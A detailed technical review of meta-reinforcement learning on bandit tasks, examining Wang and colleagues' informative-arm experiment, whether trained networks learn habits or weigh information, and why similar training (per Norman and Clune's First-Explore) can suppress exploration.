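Pulling a11 first becomes the better choice early in training, once the network can pick the right arm after three of the ten payouts. If the network otherwise still played at random, one payout would be enough. The advantage of a11 is then positive, and the policy term begins to raise its probability. As the network pulls a11 first more often, it sees more payouts followed by pulls of the right arm, which raises the return after a11 further. The value estimate for the start of the episode also rises. When the network always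 starts with a11, the estimate approaches 12.36 and the advantage of a11 shrinks to zero. By then, pulling a candidate arm first has an advantage of about −2.4, so the network keeps starting with a11.

The training algorithm compares returns, and the return after pulling a11 is high because the network has already learned what to do next. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to represent information as valuable.

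The entropy term matters before the crossover, while the policy term is still pushing a11 down. The two terms balance at a probability for each arm that depends on the payoffs and the entropy coefficient. If later pulls are random, pulling a11 first earns 0.85 less on average than pulling a candidate. With a coefficient of 1.0, a11 then gets about 4% of first pulls, or one in 24. With 0.5 it gets one in 56, and with 0.1 about one in 49,000. If the network has already learned to search the candidates, the shortfall grows to 1.80 and a11 becomes rarer still.

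A network takes time to reach this balance and may well learn the payouts on the way. It can also learn them from pulls of a11 later in the episode. But if it has not learned them by the time the coefficient is low, it has very few chances left. The starting value of 1.0 was high for the time. Mnih and colleagues used 0.01 for Atari games and Mirowski and colleagues used values between 0.0001 and 0.001, although the rewards in those tasks were on different scales, so the values are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues do not explain why they chose 1.0. They used the same schedule for all four of their bandit experiments, so they did not choose it specially for the informative arm.

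However, a later paper, *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, reports its best results without an entropy term. It compares 24 combinations of design choices on four-armed bandits whose payoffs drift over time. The best combination was an LSTM with random noise in its computations, trained with advantage actor-critic. In a drifting bandit, though, any arm may become the best one, so ordinary rewards give a network a reason to try it. Arm a11 is never the best, and until the network can use the information in its payouts, it chooses a11 only at random.

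### The published result and its gaps

Wang and colleagues report that the network sampled a11 once, despite the short-term loss of reward, and then pulled the high-paying arm "deterministically". Thompson sampling came second and UCB last, as expected from the payoffs. Wang and colleagues don't give the network's average reward in the text, but the behaviour they describe would earn the optimal 20.55.

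A few dozen episodes would show nearly everything a single trained network does on this task. The network has one set of probabilities for its first pull and only ten different targets to deal with afterwards, and the payoffs contain no randomness. It is still unclear how often training produces a network like this.

Wang and colleagues leave out most of what a reader would need to answer it. For this experiment they do not give:

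- the number of networks they trained
- the number of training episodes, and so the speed at which the entropy coefficient fell
- the share of networks that never learned to pull a11 first
- results for other payouts of a11, other episode lengths or other discount factors

Wang and colleagues may have trained 100 networks on the informative-arm task and shown the best five, or they may have trained a single network with settings that worked. For the two-armed bandits, they tried 100 training settings, chose the five best on half of the 300 test episodes, and plotted the average performance of those five on the other half. They write that they averaged the best five "for all figures", but it isn't clear that this includes the informative-arm task. Their list of settings marks the learning rate and the discount factor as "tuned" for the two-armed bandits, but gives fixed values, 0.001 and 0.8,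 for the informative-arm task, which has eleven arms.

If they did show the best five of 100 runs, the failure rate could still be high. For example, if only one training run in ten finds the strategy, the chance that at least five out of 100 find it is about 98%, and a plot of the best five would look perfect. Choosing the runs on one half of the test episodes and plotting the other half protects against networks that were lucky in the test, but readers could still mistake the best runs for typical ones.

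Reporting the best few runs was normal at DeepMind in 2016. Mnih and colleagues averaged the best five of 50 runs in many of their plots, and Mirowski and colleagues averaged the best five of 64. But both groups also published plots of all their runs, which show how quickly performance drops from the best run to the worst.

Wang and colleagues reported how often training succeeded in one of their own experiments, which adapted a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys in 1949. In each episode the network saw the same two pictures several times, in changing positions, and one of the two always brought a reward. A network that has learned the task can pick the rewarded picture every time after a single choice. The researchers trained 100 networks with the best settings they had found, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance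 events. With two stacked LSTMs, 43% of the networks reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26% for a single LSTM. Their plot of performance during training averages only the top 40 of the 100 seeds, so it leaves out the 60 worst runs.

These rates don't apply to the bandit. The Harlow task uses images as input, up to 3,600 steps per episode and several separate movements for each choice, while the bandit has five pulls and no images. The benefit of a good first pull also comes far sooner in the bandit, so its success rate may well have been much higher. But the Harlow result shows that the method could fail in more than half of all runs even with good settings. Wang and colleagues counted the failures when they looked at this question directly, but they published no such count for the informative arm.

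None of this undermines the claim that training on reward alone can produce a network that pulls a11 first. One network is enough to show that, and Wang and colleagues offered the experiment as a proof of concept. Claims about how readily the behaviour appears or how far it extends need more evidence.

Another limit is that the experiment used only one set of payoffs and settings. Changing the discount factor alone could change the best first pull. In 2018 Wang and colleagues trained a network of the same size on a two-armed bandit with changing payoffs, using a discount factor of 0.1, which is below the break-even value of about 0.22 for the eleven-armed task. With a discount factor of 0.1 in the eleven-armed task, starting with a11 would give an average discounted return of 1.11, against 1.60 for blind search, so a perfectly trained network would learn not to pull a11 first. Wang and colleagues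 did not test a11 with an immediate loss of reward near the break-even point or beyond it, where a network that had learned to weigh that loss against the information gained should stop pulling a11.

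## What kind of strategy the agent learned

In the caption to their plot of the result, Wang and colleagues write that the learned procedure "pays immediate cost to gain information to improve long-run returns". This attributes a purpose to the network as well as a behaviour. The network pulls a11 first and then pulls the arm that a11's payout identifies. At least three different strategies would produce this behaviour, and they would lead to different choices only in situations that the 2016 experiment did not include.

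The simplest strategy is to always pull the informative arm, a11, first. This arm has the same position in every episode, its reward always identifies the best arm by the same code, and the information is always worth the reward lost by pulling it. A network can therefore play perfectly by storing "start with a11" in its weights, without estimating what the information is worth.

A network might instead learn to pull a11 only when the information is worth at least as much as the reward given up. Its first pull would then depend on how many pulls remain, how much reward it would lose by pulling a11, and what information it already has. This strategy would work across the range of training conditions and perhaps for conditions between them.

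The broadest possibility is that training gave the network a general preference for information. The network would then seek information in tasks that look nothing like the bandit, perhaps even where the information had no use.

The design of the 2016 task makes the network's probabilities for the first pull the same in every episode, so they can't depend on what the information is worth in a particular episode. "Fixed opening move" therefore exactly describes the frozen network's first pull. If any process compared the reward given up for information with the benefit of having it, it was the outer loop, over many episodes of training.

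The network plays the Bayes-optimal policy, but that also doesn't show whether it weighs information or follows a habit. In this task, the policy is a fixed opening followed by a code with ten entries, so either kind of network would play it. It is still unknown what the same method would produce if the value of the information changed from one episode to the next.

The word "sacrifice" is also accurate only for single pulls. The network gives up 0.85 in expected reward on the first pull, but the outer loop trains it on the discounted total for the whole episode. That total is 12.36 for a player who starts with a11 and 6.81 for the best player who never uses it, so the result doesn't show the network acting against the quantity its training maximised.

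### Controls that would tell the strategies apart

Watching a trained agent succeed often reveals little about how it does so. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, using recurrent agents in small grid worlds. In one of these, a reward lies at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze, and the floor is either grass or sand. One agent trained only in mazes where each type of floor always went with the same reward side, and another trained on all four combinations. In mazes like those the first agent trained on, both agents went to the correct end at least 98% of the time. The experimenters then chose at random whether to move the reward to the other end, leaving the floor as it was. Across these runs, the first agent went to the reward only about half of the time, because it had been following the floor. The second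 still went to the reward in more than 99% of runs.

Another of their examples is closer to the informative arm. A room contains a key and a door with a reward behind it. An agent that trained with both open and closed doors fetches the key only when the door is closed. An agent that trained only with closed doors fetches the key even when the door is open. The two agents behave the same way in a room with a closed door. The 2016 network is like the second agent, since it trained only on episodes in which pulling a11 was the right choice.

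Five changes to the eleven-armed task would play the part of the open door. (The averages are calculated from the published payoffs.)

- Episodes of one pull. The information arrives too late to use, so the best choice is a candidate.
- An a11 whose payout is random. The program draws the payout without regard to the target, so the code means nothing. A player who pulls a11 first and then searches the candidates averages 8.55, against 11.0 for searching from the start.
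- A target revealed in advance. A player who goes straight to it collects 25, while a player who still opens with a11 averages 20.55.
- A higher price. Pulling a11 costs a fee, and a separate input delivers the code.
- An informative arm that moves. It takes a new position in each episode, and a cue marks where it is. If all eleven positions are equally likely, a network that has stored only the old position pulls an ordinary arm in ten episodes out of eleven.

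The table gives the first pull that each strategy would lead to, assuming that the network receives the relevant facts before it chooses.

| Test | Fixed opening move | Weighing the information | General preference for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull only | a11 | a candidate | a11 |
| a11 pays at random | a11 | a candidate | a candidate |
| Target revealed in advance | a11 | the target | the target |
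| Fee too high to be worth paying | a11 | a candidate | a11, up to some still higher fee |
| Informative arm moves | the old position | the marked arm | the marked arm |
| Unfamiliar task with an informative action | no tendency | no tendency | the informative action |

The one-pull episode is the cleanest test of whether a network prefers information for its own sake, because the information is real but useless. A network with that preference would not pull a11 once it knew the target, since there would be nothing left to learn. (Mere attraction to unpredictable payouts would be something else again, and would show up as a liking for the random a11.)

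These tests would be uninformative on the 2016 network. It receives the number of the current pull but not the number of pulls left, and it has no input for a fee, a cue or a revealed target. It would pull a11 first in every test because it could not detect the change. An experimenter would have to train a new network with these extra inputs and vary the conditions between episodes.

Training on every condition creates a second difficulty, because the network may just learn a longer list of fixed moves, one for each condition. For example, when a cue marks the informative arm, "start with the marked arm" is as much a habit as "start with a11", only more abstract. Convincing tests therefore need combinations of conditions that the network did not see in training.

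A larger penalty for pulling a11 suits this, because the payoffs determine the exact penalty at which a player should stop pulling it. That threshold depends on the length of the episode.

| Pulls in the episode | Highest fee worth paying, all pulls counted equally | With a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose a network were trained on episodes of two, three and five pulls with many different fees, then tested on episodes of four pulls. If it stopped pulling a11 when the fee passed about 4.2, it would have learned the trade-off between the fee and episode length, at least between the cases it was trained on. If it kept pulling a11 at fees of 8 or 10, it would have either a habit of pulling that arm or a preference for information, and the moving arm could help to distinguish the two.

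Nobody appears to have published any of these five controls on the eleven-armed task, and Wang and colleagues ran none of them. Their test without the reward input shows that a network needs the payouts to play well, but that concerns the pulls after a11, not the decision to pull it. The related bandit that Arumugam and Griffiths gave to language models also keeps its revealing action in a fixed position, at index 0.

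### Evidence from bandits without a revealing arm

The one-pull control is most similar to a psychology experiment called the horizon task. A player sees four prescribed pulls of a two-armed bandit and then makes either one free choice or six. In some games, three of the prescribed pulls are of one arm and one is of the other. If players choose the less familiar arm more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, they are adjusting their exploration to how many choices remain in which to benefit from it.

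In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained recurrent networks on the same games and found that the number of remaining choices strongly affected how often the networks picked the less familiar arm (F = 56.50, about 20% of the variance). The effect appeared on the first free choice, so the networks must have been able to tell long games from short ones. Binz and Schulz also limited the number of bits each network could use to store its weights. The effect grew as the limit rose, which suggests that weighing information takes more capacity than a simpler rule.

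This is good evidence that recurrent meta-reinforcement learning can produce a network that weighs information, provided that training includes both long and short games. It doesn't show that the network would weigh information from an arm known to be bad. In the horizon task, a network can try the less familiar arm because it may be the better one, whereas the informative arm is known not to be.

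Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the general claim that this kind of training leads to Bayes-optimal play. They chose tasks with a computable standard of comparison, including four two-armed bandits with independent arms and 20 pulls per episode. In two of these, each pull either succeeded or failed, and in the other two the payoffs had Gaussian noise. For each task they trained ten networks, each with an LSTM layer of 256 units, for 100 million steps. Over 500 episodes, the networks earned almost the same reward as players that used the Gittins index. The ten networks for each task behaved differently early in training but ended up playing in nearly the same way.

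Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the players kept in memory. They gave both players the same history, trained a small additional network to translate one player's memory into the other's, and checked whether the translated memory still led to the same choices. Translating the LSTM's memory into the Gittins player's records worked well, but the reverse often did not. They think this is because the Gittins player needs only the number of successes and failures for each arm, while the LSTM probably also keeps traces of their order, which can't be recovered from the counts. Part of the match in memory doesn't come from training, however. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memories that resembled the Gittins player's records, probably because a large random recurrent network preserves most of its history anyway. The match in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than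 the match in memory.

When the arms are independent, trained networks can come very close to a strong player that tracks uncertainty, which supports the idea that they weigh information within the family of tasks they trained on. Calling that player "Bayes-optimal" slightly overstates the standard, because the Gittins index is only a heuristic in games of fixed length. These tasks have no informative arm, though. Mikulik and colleagues add that their conclusion depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training reaching it. They expect that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks.

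In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) used a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gives 0 and the other has an average reward that changes between episodes, with a mean of −1. Trying the second arm therefore loses 1 per pull on average, but it sometimes turns out to be worth keeping. They calculated how much exploration is optimal for different lifetimes (their term for the length of an episode) and levels of uncertainty, then trained LSTM networks of 48 units under each combination. As the theory predicted, the networks always took the sure 0 when the lifetime was too short or the rewards too noisy for exploration to be worthwhile, and explored otherwise. Near the border, in conditions where exploring was still optimal, 1,000 networks that differed only in their initialization split into a group that explored and a group that never did. In a maze with rewards of three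 sizes, agents trained on short lifetimes kept returning to the small reward whose position never changed, and agents trained for one lifetime did worse when they had more or less time than in training. These results support the explanation that the weighing happens in the outer loop, which set the amount of exploration according to how much reward it would lose. However, each network trained under a single set of conditions and learned a policy suited to them, so the poor results at other lifetimes count against a general preference for information. The uncertain arm also differs from an informative arm because it may itself turn out to be the best one.

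In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) studied what a recurrent agent's network carries in its memory. They used a bandit with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and ten pulls per run. The trained network picked its first arm at random, then pulled the rewarding arm for the rest of the run. Its average score was 9.5, the best possible. They compared it with a second network whose memory they cleared after every pull, but which received the identity of the current bandit as an input from the second pull onwards. The two networks learned at a similar pace and reached the same score. Alver and Precup conclude that an ordinary network's memory acts as a belief about which task it is facing.

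The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Equal scores show that knowing which bandit is being played would be enough to reach this level of play, but the comparison did not examine the network's activations. The agent also gives up no expected reward on its first pull in this bandit, because both arms look equally good at the start. In the eleven-armed task, the finding helps explain how a network uses the code after pulling a11, since the payout identifies which of ten bandits it is playing. It does not establish whether the network pulls a11 out of habit or by calculation, because its memory is empty at that point.

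Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem in interpreting their "two-step task". In this task, the first choice usually leads to one of two places and sometimes to the other. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these roles are assigned at random in each episode. If an unusual route ends in a reward, a simple learner repeats its first choice, while a planner switches to the other choice because that one usually leads to the place that gave the reward. The trained network chose like a planner. Alver and Precup see this as expected, because they think a network can't keep accurate beliefs without a model of where its choices lead. But Wang and colleagues noted that a system without look-ahead can make the same choices if it represents its situation in a suitable way, and they suspected that their network worked like this.

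Both explanations can be partly right. The weights may encode where each choice usually leads even if the network never simulates a sequence of moves before acting. Wang and colleagues' caution is safer for the informative arm, because there the network can look as if it plans ahead even if its weights contain only an opening move and ten associations.

### From one informative arm to information-seeking in general

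The 2016 result shows that training on ordinary rewards can lead an agent to give up immediate reward by pulling an arm that helps only through the information it reveals. It doesn't establish the broader claim that such training will make systems seek information in general. That claim would also require showing that training strengthened something broader than "start with a11", that this broader tendency holds in tasks where information comes from a different kind of source, and that it persists when the agent must give up more reward or the benefit comes later.

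The eleven-armed task can't provide any of this, because it has only one source of information, always in the same place and with the same code. A network with a broad tendency to seek information and a network with a narrow habit earn the same reward in every episode, so training in the outer loop doesn't favor the broad tendency. Researchers also couldn't test the trained network on many other tasks, because it has outputs for only eleven arms and inputs for little besides eleven possible payouts.

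Related experiments suggest that the strategy a network learns transfers to some tasks outside its training set, but not to all of them. In Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits with linked arms, networks trained on success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.25 and 0.75, also did well on linked bandits with other probabilities. On the hardest pair, 0.4 and 0.6, they did about as well as networks trained on that pair. Networks trained only on the hardest pair transferred poorly to the others, and every network trained on linked arms did worse when the arms were not linked.

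Déletang and colleagues measured the same fading in a square room. An agent trained with the reward only in the southern part collected it 99% of the time in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An agent trained with rewards everywhere scored about 99% in all four. Alver and Precup list harsher failures from other studies, including a simulated ant robot that had learned to run forwards and couldn't run backwards. They explain that the memory can't form a correct belief about a task that was never among the possibilities in training.

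*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points to a further obstacle. Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were, whereas a general information-seeker would need to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and investigate it for that reason. In the paper, agents responded to their own lack of knowledge only after the researchers changed the training method. A network that weighs information perfectly within the family of tasks it was trained on might therefore have no particular tendency to investigate outside it.

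A better test of the general claim would train one network on many families of tasks in which the informative action varies in appearance, position and how much reward the agent gives up to take it, and is sometimes worthless. It would then measure whether the network gives up reward for information in families left out of training. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) come close in one respect in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to choose queries and then name the correct hypothesis, such as which arm of a bandit is best. With its weights fixed, the trained system gathered evidence on new tasks about as well as competing adaptive methods. But finding the answer was the objective, and the system gave up no other reward for information. Its success shows that training can teach evidence-gathering under that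 objective, but leaves open whether ordinary rewards would have the same effect.

Even so, a learned habit can matter a great deal. Suppose that a system trains on thousands of varied tasks, and that in most of them it gets more reward if it first gathers information, for example by opening a file or testing an option. The outer loop then reinforces this step in many settings, so the habit becomes broad. In ordinary tasks, the system would behave much the same whether it had a habit, weighed the value of the information or had a general preference for it. But where information is useless or not worth the effort of getting it, a habit could be worse than the alternatives, because it includes no step at which the system would decide to stop. This happened on a small scale with the agent that fetched its key while the door stood open.

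Varied training could also teach an agent when not to gather information, as it did for the agent that saw both open and closed doors. Whether an agent develops a broad habit of gathering information, and whether it learns when to stop, would therefore depend on how many training tasks reward the extra step and how many penalise it.

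## Why similar training can end in never paying for information

Training on ordinary rewards can also produce a network that never explores, even on a task where exploring would more than double its reward. Norman and Clune (2023) showed this in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, using RL² on a bandit with only ten arms. They argue that early training suppresses exploration before the network has learned to use what it finds by exploring. The eleven-armed task carried the same risk, so the 2016 success also needs an explanation.

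### A safe arm that carries no information

In this bandit an episode lasts 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. For each of the other nine, the program draws an average payoff from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and it adds fresh noise to every pull. A blind pull of one of these nine arms therefore brings 0 on average. The best of them averages about 1.5, however, and in about 96% of bandits at least one of them beats the safe arm. (These two figures follow from the published payoffs.)

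A player who can use the results benefits from exploring. Trying one uncertain arm gives up 0.5 on average. If the player then stays with that arm when it looks better than 0.5 and otherwise returns to the safe arm, it gains at least 0.13 on each later pull. Four later pulls recover the loss, and the episode has up to 99.

Norman and Clune trained RL² five times on this bandit, and four of the networks learned to pull only the safe arm. Those four earned 0.5 per pull, or 50 per episode. Since the mean over the five runs was 56.1, the fifth network must have earned about 80. The table gives the mean totals for this bandit and for a second version in which the safe arm gives a reward of 0.

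| Player | Safe arm pays 0.5 | Safe arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore (their own method) | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

Raising the safe arm's reward from 0 to 0.5 cannot make the bandit harder for a capable player. The strategy that earned 117.9 in the right-hand column would earn at least as much in the left-hand one, because the same pulls would give the same reward or more. Yet the RL² networks' reward fell by more than half. A player who knew the best arm from the start would average about 149.

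RL² failed in the same way on two navigation tasks. In the first, an agent that sees only its own coordinates gets ten attempts of nine steps each on the same 9 × 9 grid. Eight hidden objects give rewards between −4 and 2. A first visit to an object loses 1 on average, so the agent has to return to the good ones to earn a positive reward on average. First-Explore averaged 2.0, while RL² averaged 0.2 because its agents rarely moved. When the rewards were between 0 and 2 instead, RL² averaged 7.2. The second task is a maze in which 70% of the goals are traps and the agent steers using 15 distance readings. RL² agents learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0 in all five runs, compared with 0.47 for First-Explore and a theoretical maximum of 0.64.

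### How training can suppress exploration

The failure occurs, according to Norman and Clune, when a task has two properties. The highest total requires actions that give up immediate reward, and those actions are worthwhile only if the player then reliably uses what they reveal. On the safe-arm bandit, their account works out like this:

1. The network starts with random weights and pulls all ten arms about equally often, whatever it has seen. If it happens on an excellent arm, it does not return to that arm more than to any other. It earns about 0.05 per pull, or 5 per episode.
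2. Because later pulls do not yet depend on earlier ones, an uncertain arm is worth only its own payoff, which is 0 on average. The safe arm brings 0.5.
3. The learning algorithm therefore raises the probability of the safe arm and lowers the other nine. It does this on every pull of the episode.
4. Once the network pulls almost nothing but the safe arm, nearly all its rewards are 0.5. It seldom meets an excellent arm, so it gets almost no practice at returning to one. Exploring continues to lose reward, and the network stops improving.

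A network benefits from exploring only if it can use what it finds, but it can learn to use what it finds only while it still explores. When the safe arm gives a reward of 0, pulling an uncertain arm without knowing its value loses nothing on average, so the network keeps exploring long enough to learn to use the results.

On this account, longer training does not help, and results on the grid task support that. RL² and VariBAD, a later method that trains a separate part of the network to infer which task it is facing, settled on standing still almost immediately. HyperX, which builds on VariBAD, adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and shrinks it to zero by the end of training. Its agents moved more, but mostly over squares they had already visited, and they nearly stopped moving as the bonus faded. Training HyperX for ten times as long, or a tenth as long, gave the same result.

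The HyperX runs show that temporarily encouraging exploration isn't sufficient by itself. This is relevant to the 2016 experiment, where the entropy term also decayed to zero.

Lange and Sprekeler's results are consistent with this. Near the border, where exploring was still optimal, some of their thousand networks learned to explore and others never did. Norman and Clune suspect a similar limit in AdA, a large DeepMind agent that adapts to new tasks through memory. Its developers observed that it always maximised the reward of its current attempt. Norman and Clune did not test AdA, so this remains a guess.

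### Two policies in place of one

First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. They share a transformer and differ only in its last layer. On each new bandit, the two policies take turns pulling an arm, starting with the explore policy. Both choose arms using a record that contains only the explore policy's pulls so far and their results.

The exploit policy learns to imitate its own pulls that equalled or beat its best result so far on the same bandit. The explore policy learns to imitate the exploratory pulls after which the exploit policy beat its previous best. The reward from an exploratory pull doesn't affect whether the explore policy learns to imitate it, so a low reward can't make the policy avoid an arm. The exploit policy therefore always has new discoveries to practise on, even at the start, when exploration is random.

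After training, the program tests different numbers of exploratory pulls on new bandits and keeps the number with the highest average total reward. On the safe-arm bandit, the combined player earned close to 0 per pull for about the first ten pulls, then abruptly began earning nearly the best possible reward.

This design removes the cause of the suppression, but it also no longer accounts for how much reward a particular pull sacrifices. Lost reward matters only when the program chooses how many exploratory pulls to allow. The explore policy favours whatever improves the exploit policy's results, regardless of how much reward it gives up for the information. Norman and Clune acknowledge this danger with the example of a robot cook that endangers people or damages the kitchen while trying a new recipe, although its rewards penalise both. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore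 policy's training.

Norman and Clune list other limits of the method too. The explore policy gets credit only for the next exploiting step, so it does not plan a series of explorations. Suppose someone explores a plain over four days and has to start from the centre every morning. Walking a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as walking one quarter of the plain, but the explorer then has to cross old ground on the following days. The method also uses the same number of exploratory pulls for every bandit, even if fewer would be enough for some. They do not claim that the method trains quickly.

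On the eleven-armed task, First-Explore should in principle learn to pull a11, because the arm's low reward would not count against pulling it during training. One exploratory pull followed by four exploitative pulls would earn the optimal total of 20.55. Norman and Clune did not test First-Explore on a bandit with an informative arm.

E-RL², an older and more direct method, leaves the rewards of the first few attempts out of the training objective. Norman and Clune object that this makes it hard to identify during training which of those attempts helped, and that someone has to fix in advance how many attempts to leave out for all tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that make several attempts at a search question, with an option to set the reward of chosen attempts to zero. The option helped on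 ASearcher, which requires several rounds of searching, but by default the rewards of all attempts count.

### How good the network must be before information pays

The eleven-armed task has both of the properties that Norman and Clune describe. Pulling a11 first gives up reward, and an untrained network can't use its payout. The task differs from theirs in how much skill the network needs before the first pull of a11 earns back the reward it gives up. The calculation below uses only the published payoffs and appears in neither paper.

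Suppose that a partly trained network pulls a11 first and then hits the target with probability q on each of its four later pulls. When it misses, it pulls a candidate that pays 1. Each later pull then brings 1 + 4q on average, and the whole episode brings

$$0.55 + 4(1 + 4q) = 4.55 + 16q$$

How large q must be for pulling a11 first to be worthwhile depends on what the network would otherwise do. If it ignores its rewards, it can do no better than pull candidates at random for 1.4 each, or 7.0 in total, and pulling a11 first beats this once q exceeds about 0.15. If it has already learned to search the candidates competently, it earns 11.0 without a11, so q must exceed about 0.40. With the training discount of 0.8, the two thresholds become 0.19 and 0.41. Guessing at random among the ten candidates gives a q of 0.10, which is below both thresholds with or without the discount.

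A network that hits the target only slightly more often than chance therefore already gains from pulling a11, provided that it hasn't yet learned to search. Even against a competent search, it would be enough to know five of the ten payouts by heart and miss after the other five. (Three payouts are enough if the network searches after an unfamiliar one, as in the earlier account of its training.)

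The same kind of calculation for the safe-arm bandit gives a much higher threshold. Suppose a player tries each of the nine uncertain arms once, for 0 on average, and then picks the best arm with probability q on each of the remaining 91 pulls. The best arm averages about 1.49 and the other nine, including the safe arm, about −0.11, so the total is 91 × (−0.11 + 1.60q). Pulling the safe arm every time needs no memory and earns 50. To beat that, q has to exceed about 0.41, while choosing at random gives 0.10.

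| | Eleven-armed task | Safe-arm bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls per episode | 5 | 100 |
| Pulls needed to find the best arm | 1 | about 9, and the payoffs are noisy |
| Average total from random play | 6.6 | 5 |
| Best average total without memory | 7.0 | 50 |
| q needed to beat that total | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| q by chance | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The third and fourth rows matter most. In the eleven-armed task, a network that never uses its memory can raise its average reward only from 6.6 to 7.0. No candidate is better than the rest, so training gives the network little incentive to settle on one arm, and it keeps hitting the target by chance on about one in ten candidate pulls. It can learn from those rewards of 5 what to do after each payout. In the safe-arm bandit, the network can increase its reward tenfold by settling on one arm, which gives it nothing further to learn from.

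The threshold is only a rough guide. Norman and Clune also ran the grid task with milder penalties, so that slightly more than one return visit to a good object in the nine remaining attempts was enough to make up for the loss from exploring. RL² still averaged 0.4, against 4.4 for First-Explore. A low requirement doesn't help if the untrained agent can't meet it, and an agent that moves at random returns to bad squares as readily as to good ones. The calculation also doesn't show that the 2016 network went through these stages, because Wang and colleagues did not publish the course of its training.

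Adding a safe arm to the eleven-armed task, which neither group tried, would test the explanation directly. If a twelfth arm always paid 3, pulling it five times would earn 15. The optimal strategy would still start with a11 and earn 20.55, but starting with a11 would beat the safe arm only if the network's q were above about 0.65. If Norman and Clune are right, the share of training runs that never learn to use a11 should grow as the safe payoff rises from 1.4 to about 4.1, where the safe arm becomes the better choice even for a perfect player.

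### Weak points in the comparison

Norman and Clune are testing their own method, First-Explore, so their treatment of its rivals matters. On the bandit, they searched for good RL² settings separately for each value of the safe arm, which they did not do for First-Explore, and gave each RL² run 40 hours of computing against First-Explore's 20. But RL² was the only rival trained by meta-reinforcement learning on that task. They could not tune VariBAD or HyperX to do well on either version of the bandit and left both out of the comparison. They think these methods struggle because the arms' averages vary continuously, whereas their designers tested them on small sets of distinct tasks.

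First-Explore's advantage is hard to attribute to its separate policies alone, because it also uses its own training rule, in which each policy imitates its best efforts. It beat RL² by 128.4 to 117.9 even when the safe arm's reward was 0, which suggests that some of the advantage has nothing to do with giving up reward. Norman and Clune call this result surprising and make no claim about it. Comparing RL² with itself at different safe-arm rewards is cleaner, because only that reward and the settings tuned for it differ. The drop from 117.9 to 56.1 is much larger than the spread between runs.

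Each method had only five training runs. The reported p-values are below 0.00001, but the test that Norman and Clune used can't give a p-value below about 0.008 when it compares five runs with five. The samples must have been something more numerous than runs, such as individual test bandits. The p-values therefore show that these particular trained networks differ, but they don't measure how often a new training run would fail. The bandit also offers weaker support than the grid task for the claim that failure does not depend on training time, because the RL² runs were still improving after ten hours. One of the five networks did learn to explore to some extent.

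The safe-arm bandit has no revealing arm, which is the most important limit on comparing it with the 2016 experiment. The RL² networks failed to try arms that might have been the best, so the result doesn't directly show how they would treat an arm like a11. The proposed cause should still apply there, since it depends only on an early loss of reward and on a skill the network has not yet learned.

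### Later experiments on exploration

An untrained network explores at random, so training can start with too much exploration and end with too little. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trained a recurrent network with advantage actor-critic, the algorithm used in 2016, on a two-armed bandit with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and ten pulls per episode. Across ten training runs, the network at first tried more arms than it should have, and the number fell gradually during training. This agrees with Norman and Clune's account of the direction in which training changes exploration. The outcome was better here because both arms look equally good before the first pull, so there was no safe arm to keep the network from trying one and learning from the result.

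Lidayan and colleagues also tested a way to speed this up without changing the best strategy. They gave the training algorithm an extra reward of the form

$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

where $h_t$ is everything the player has seen up to pull t, and the potential $\phi$ is a score for how desirable that history is. Over a whole episode these extra rewards cancel out, except for a constant that doesn't depend on the player's choices, so they cannot make a worse strategy look better in total. For the bandit, $\phi$ was the number of times the player had pulled the first arm that paid out. The network learned to stay on a good arm sooner and still reached the optimal strategy. When the researchers used the same count directly as a bonus, the network stuck with the first arm that paid, even if this was the 0.1 arm that had been lucky once. They didn't try the method on a task where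 exploring loses reward at first.

Language models also explore less after training on bandits. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 on five-armed bandits of 50 pulls and tested it on 64 bandits of 300 pulls. Before each pull, the model received each arm's pull count and average reward. One version trained on the bandit's own rewards. Another received a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched UCB's. The table shows how often each player pulled the arm with the best record so far, and how often it went from pull 150 to the end without pulling the truly best arm.

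| Player | Average reward per pull | Pulls of the best-looking arm, first 50 pulls | Abandoned the best arm by pull 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 48.7% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 78.3% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.4% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 83.3% | 4.7% |
| Always the best-looking arm | 1.01 | 90.0% | 25.0% |

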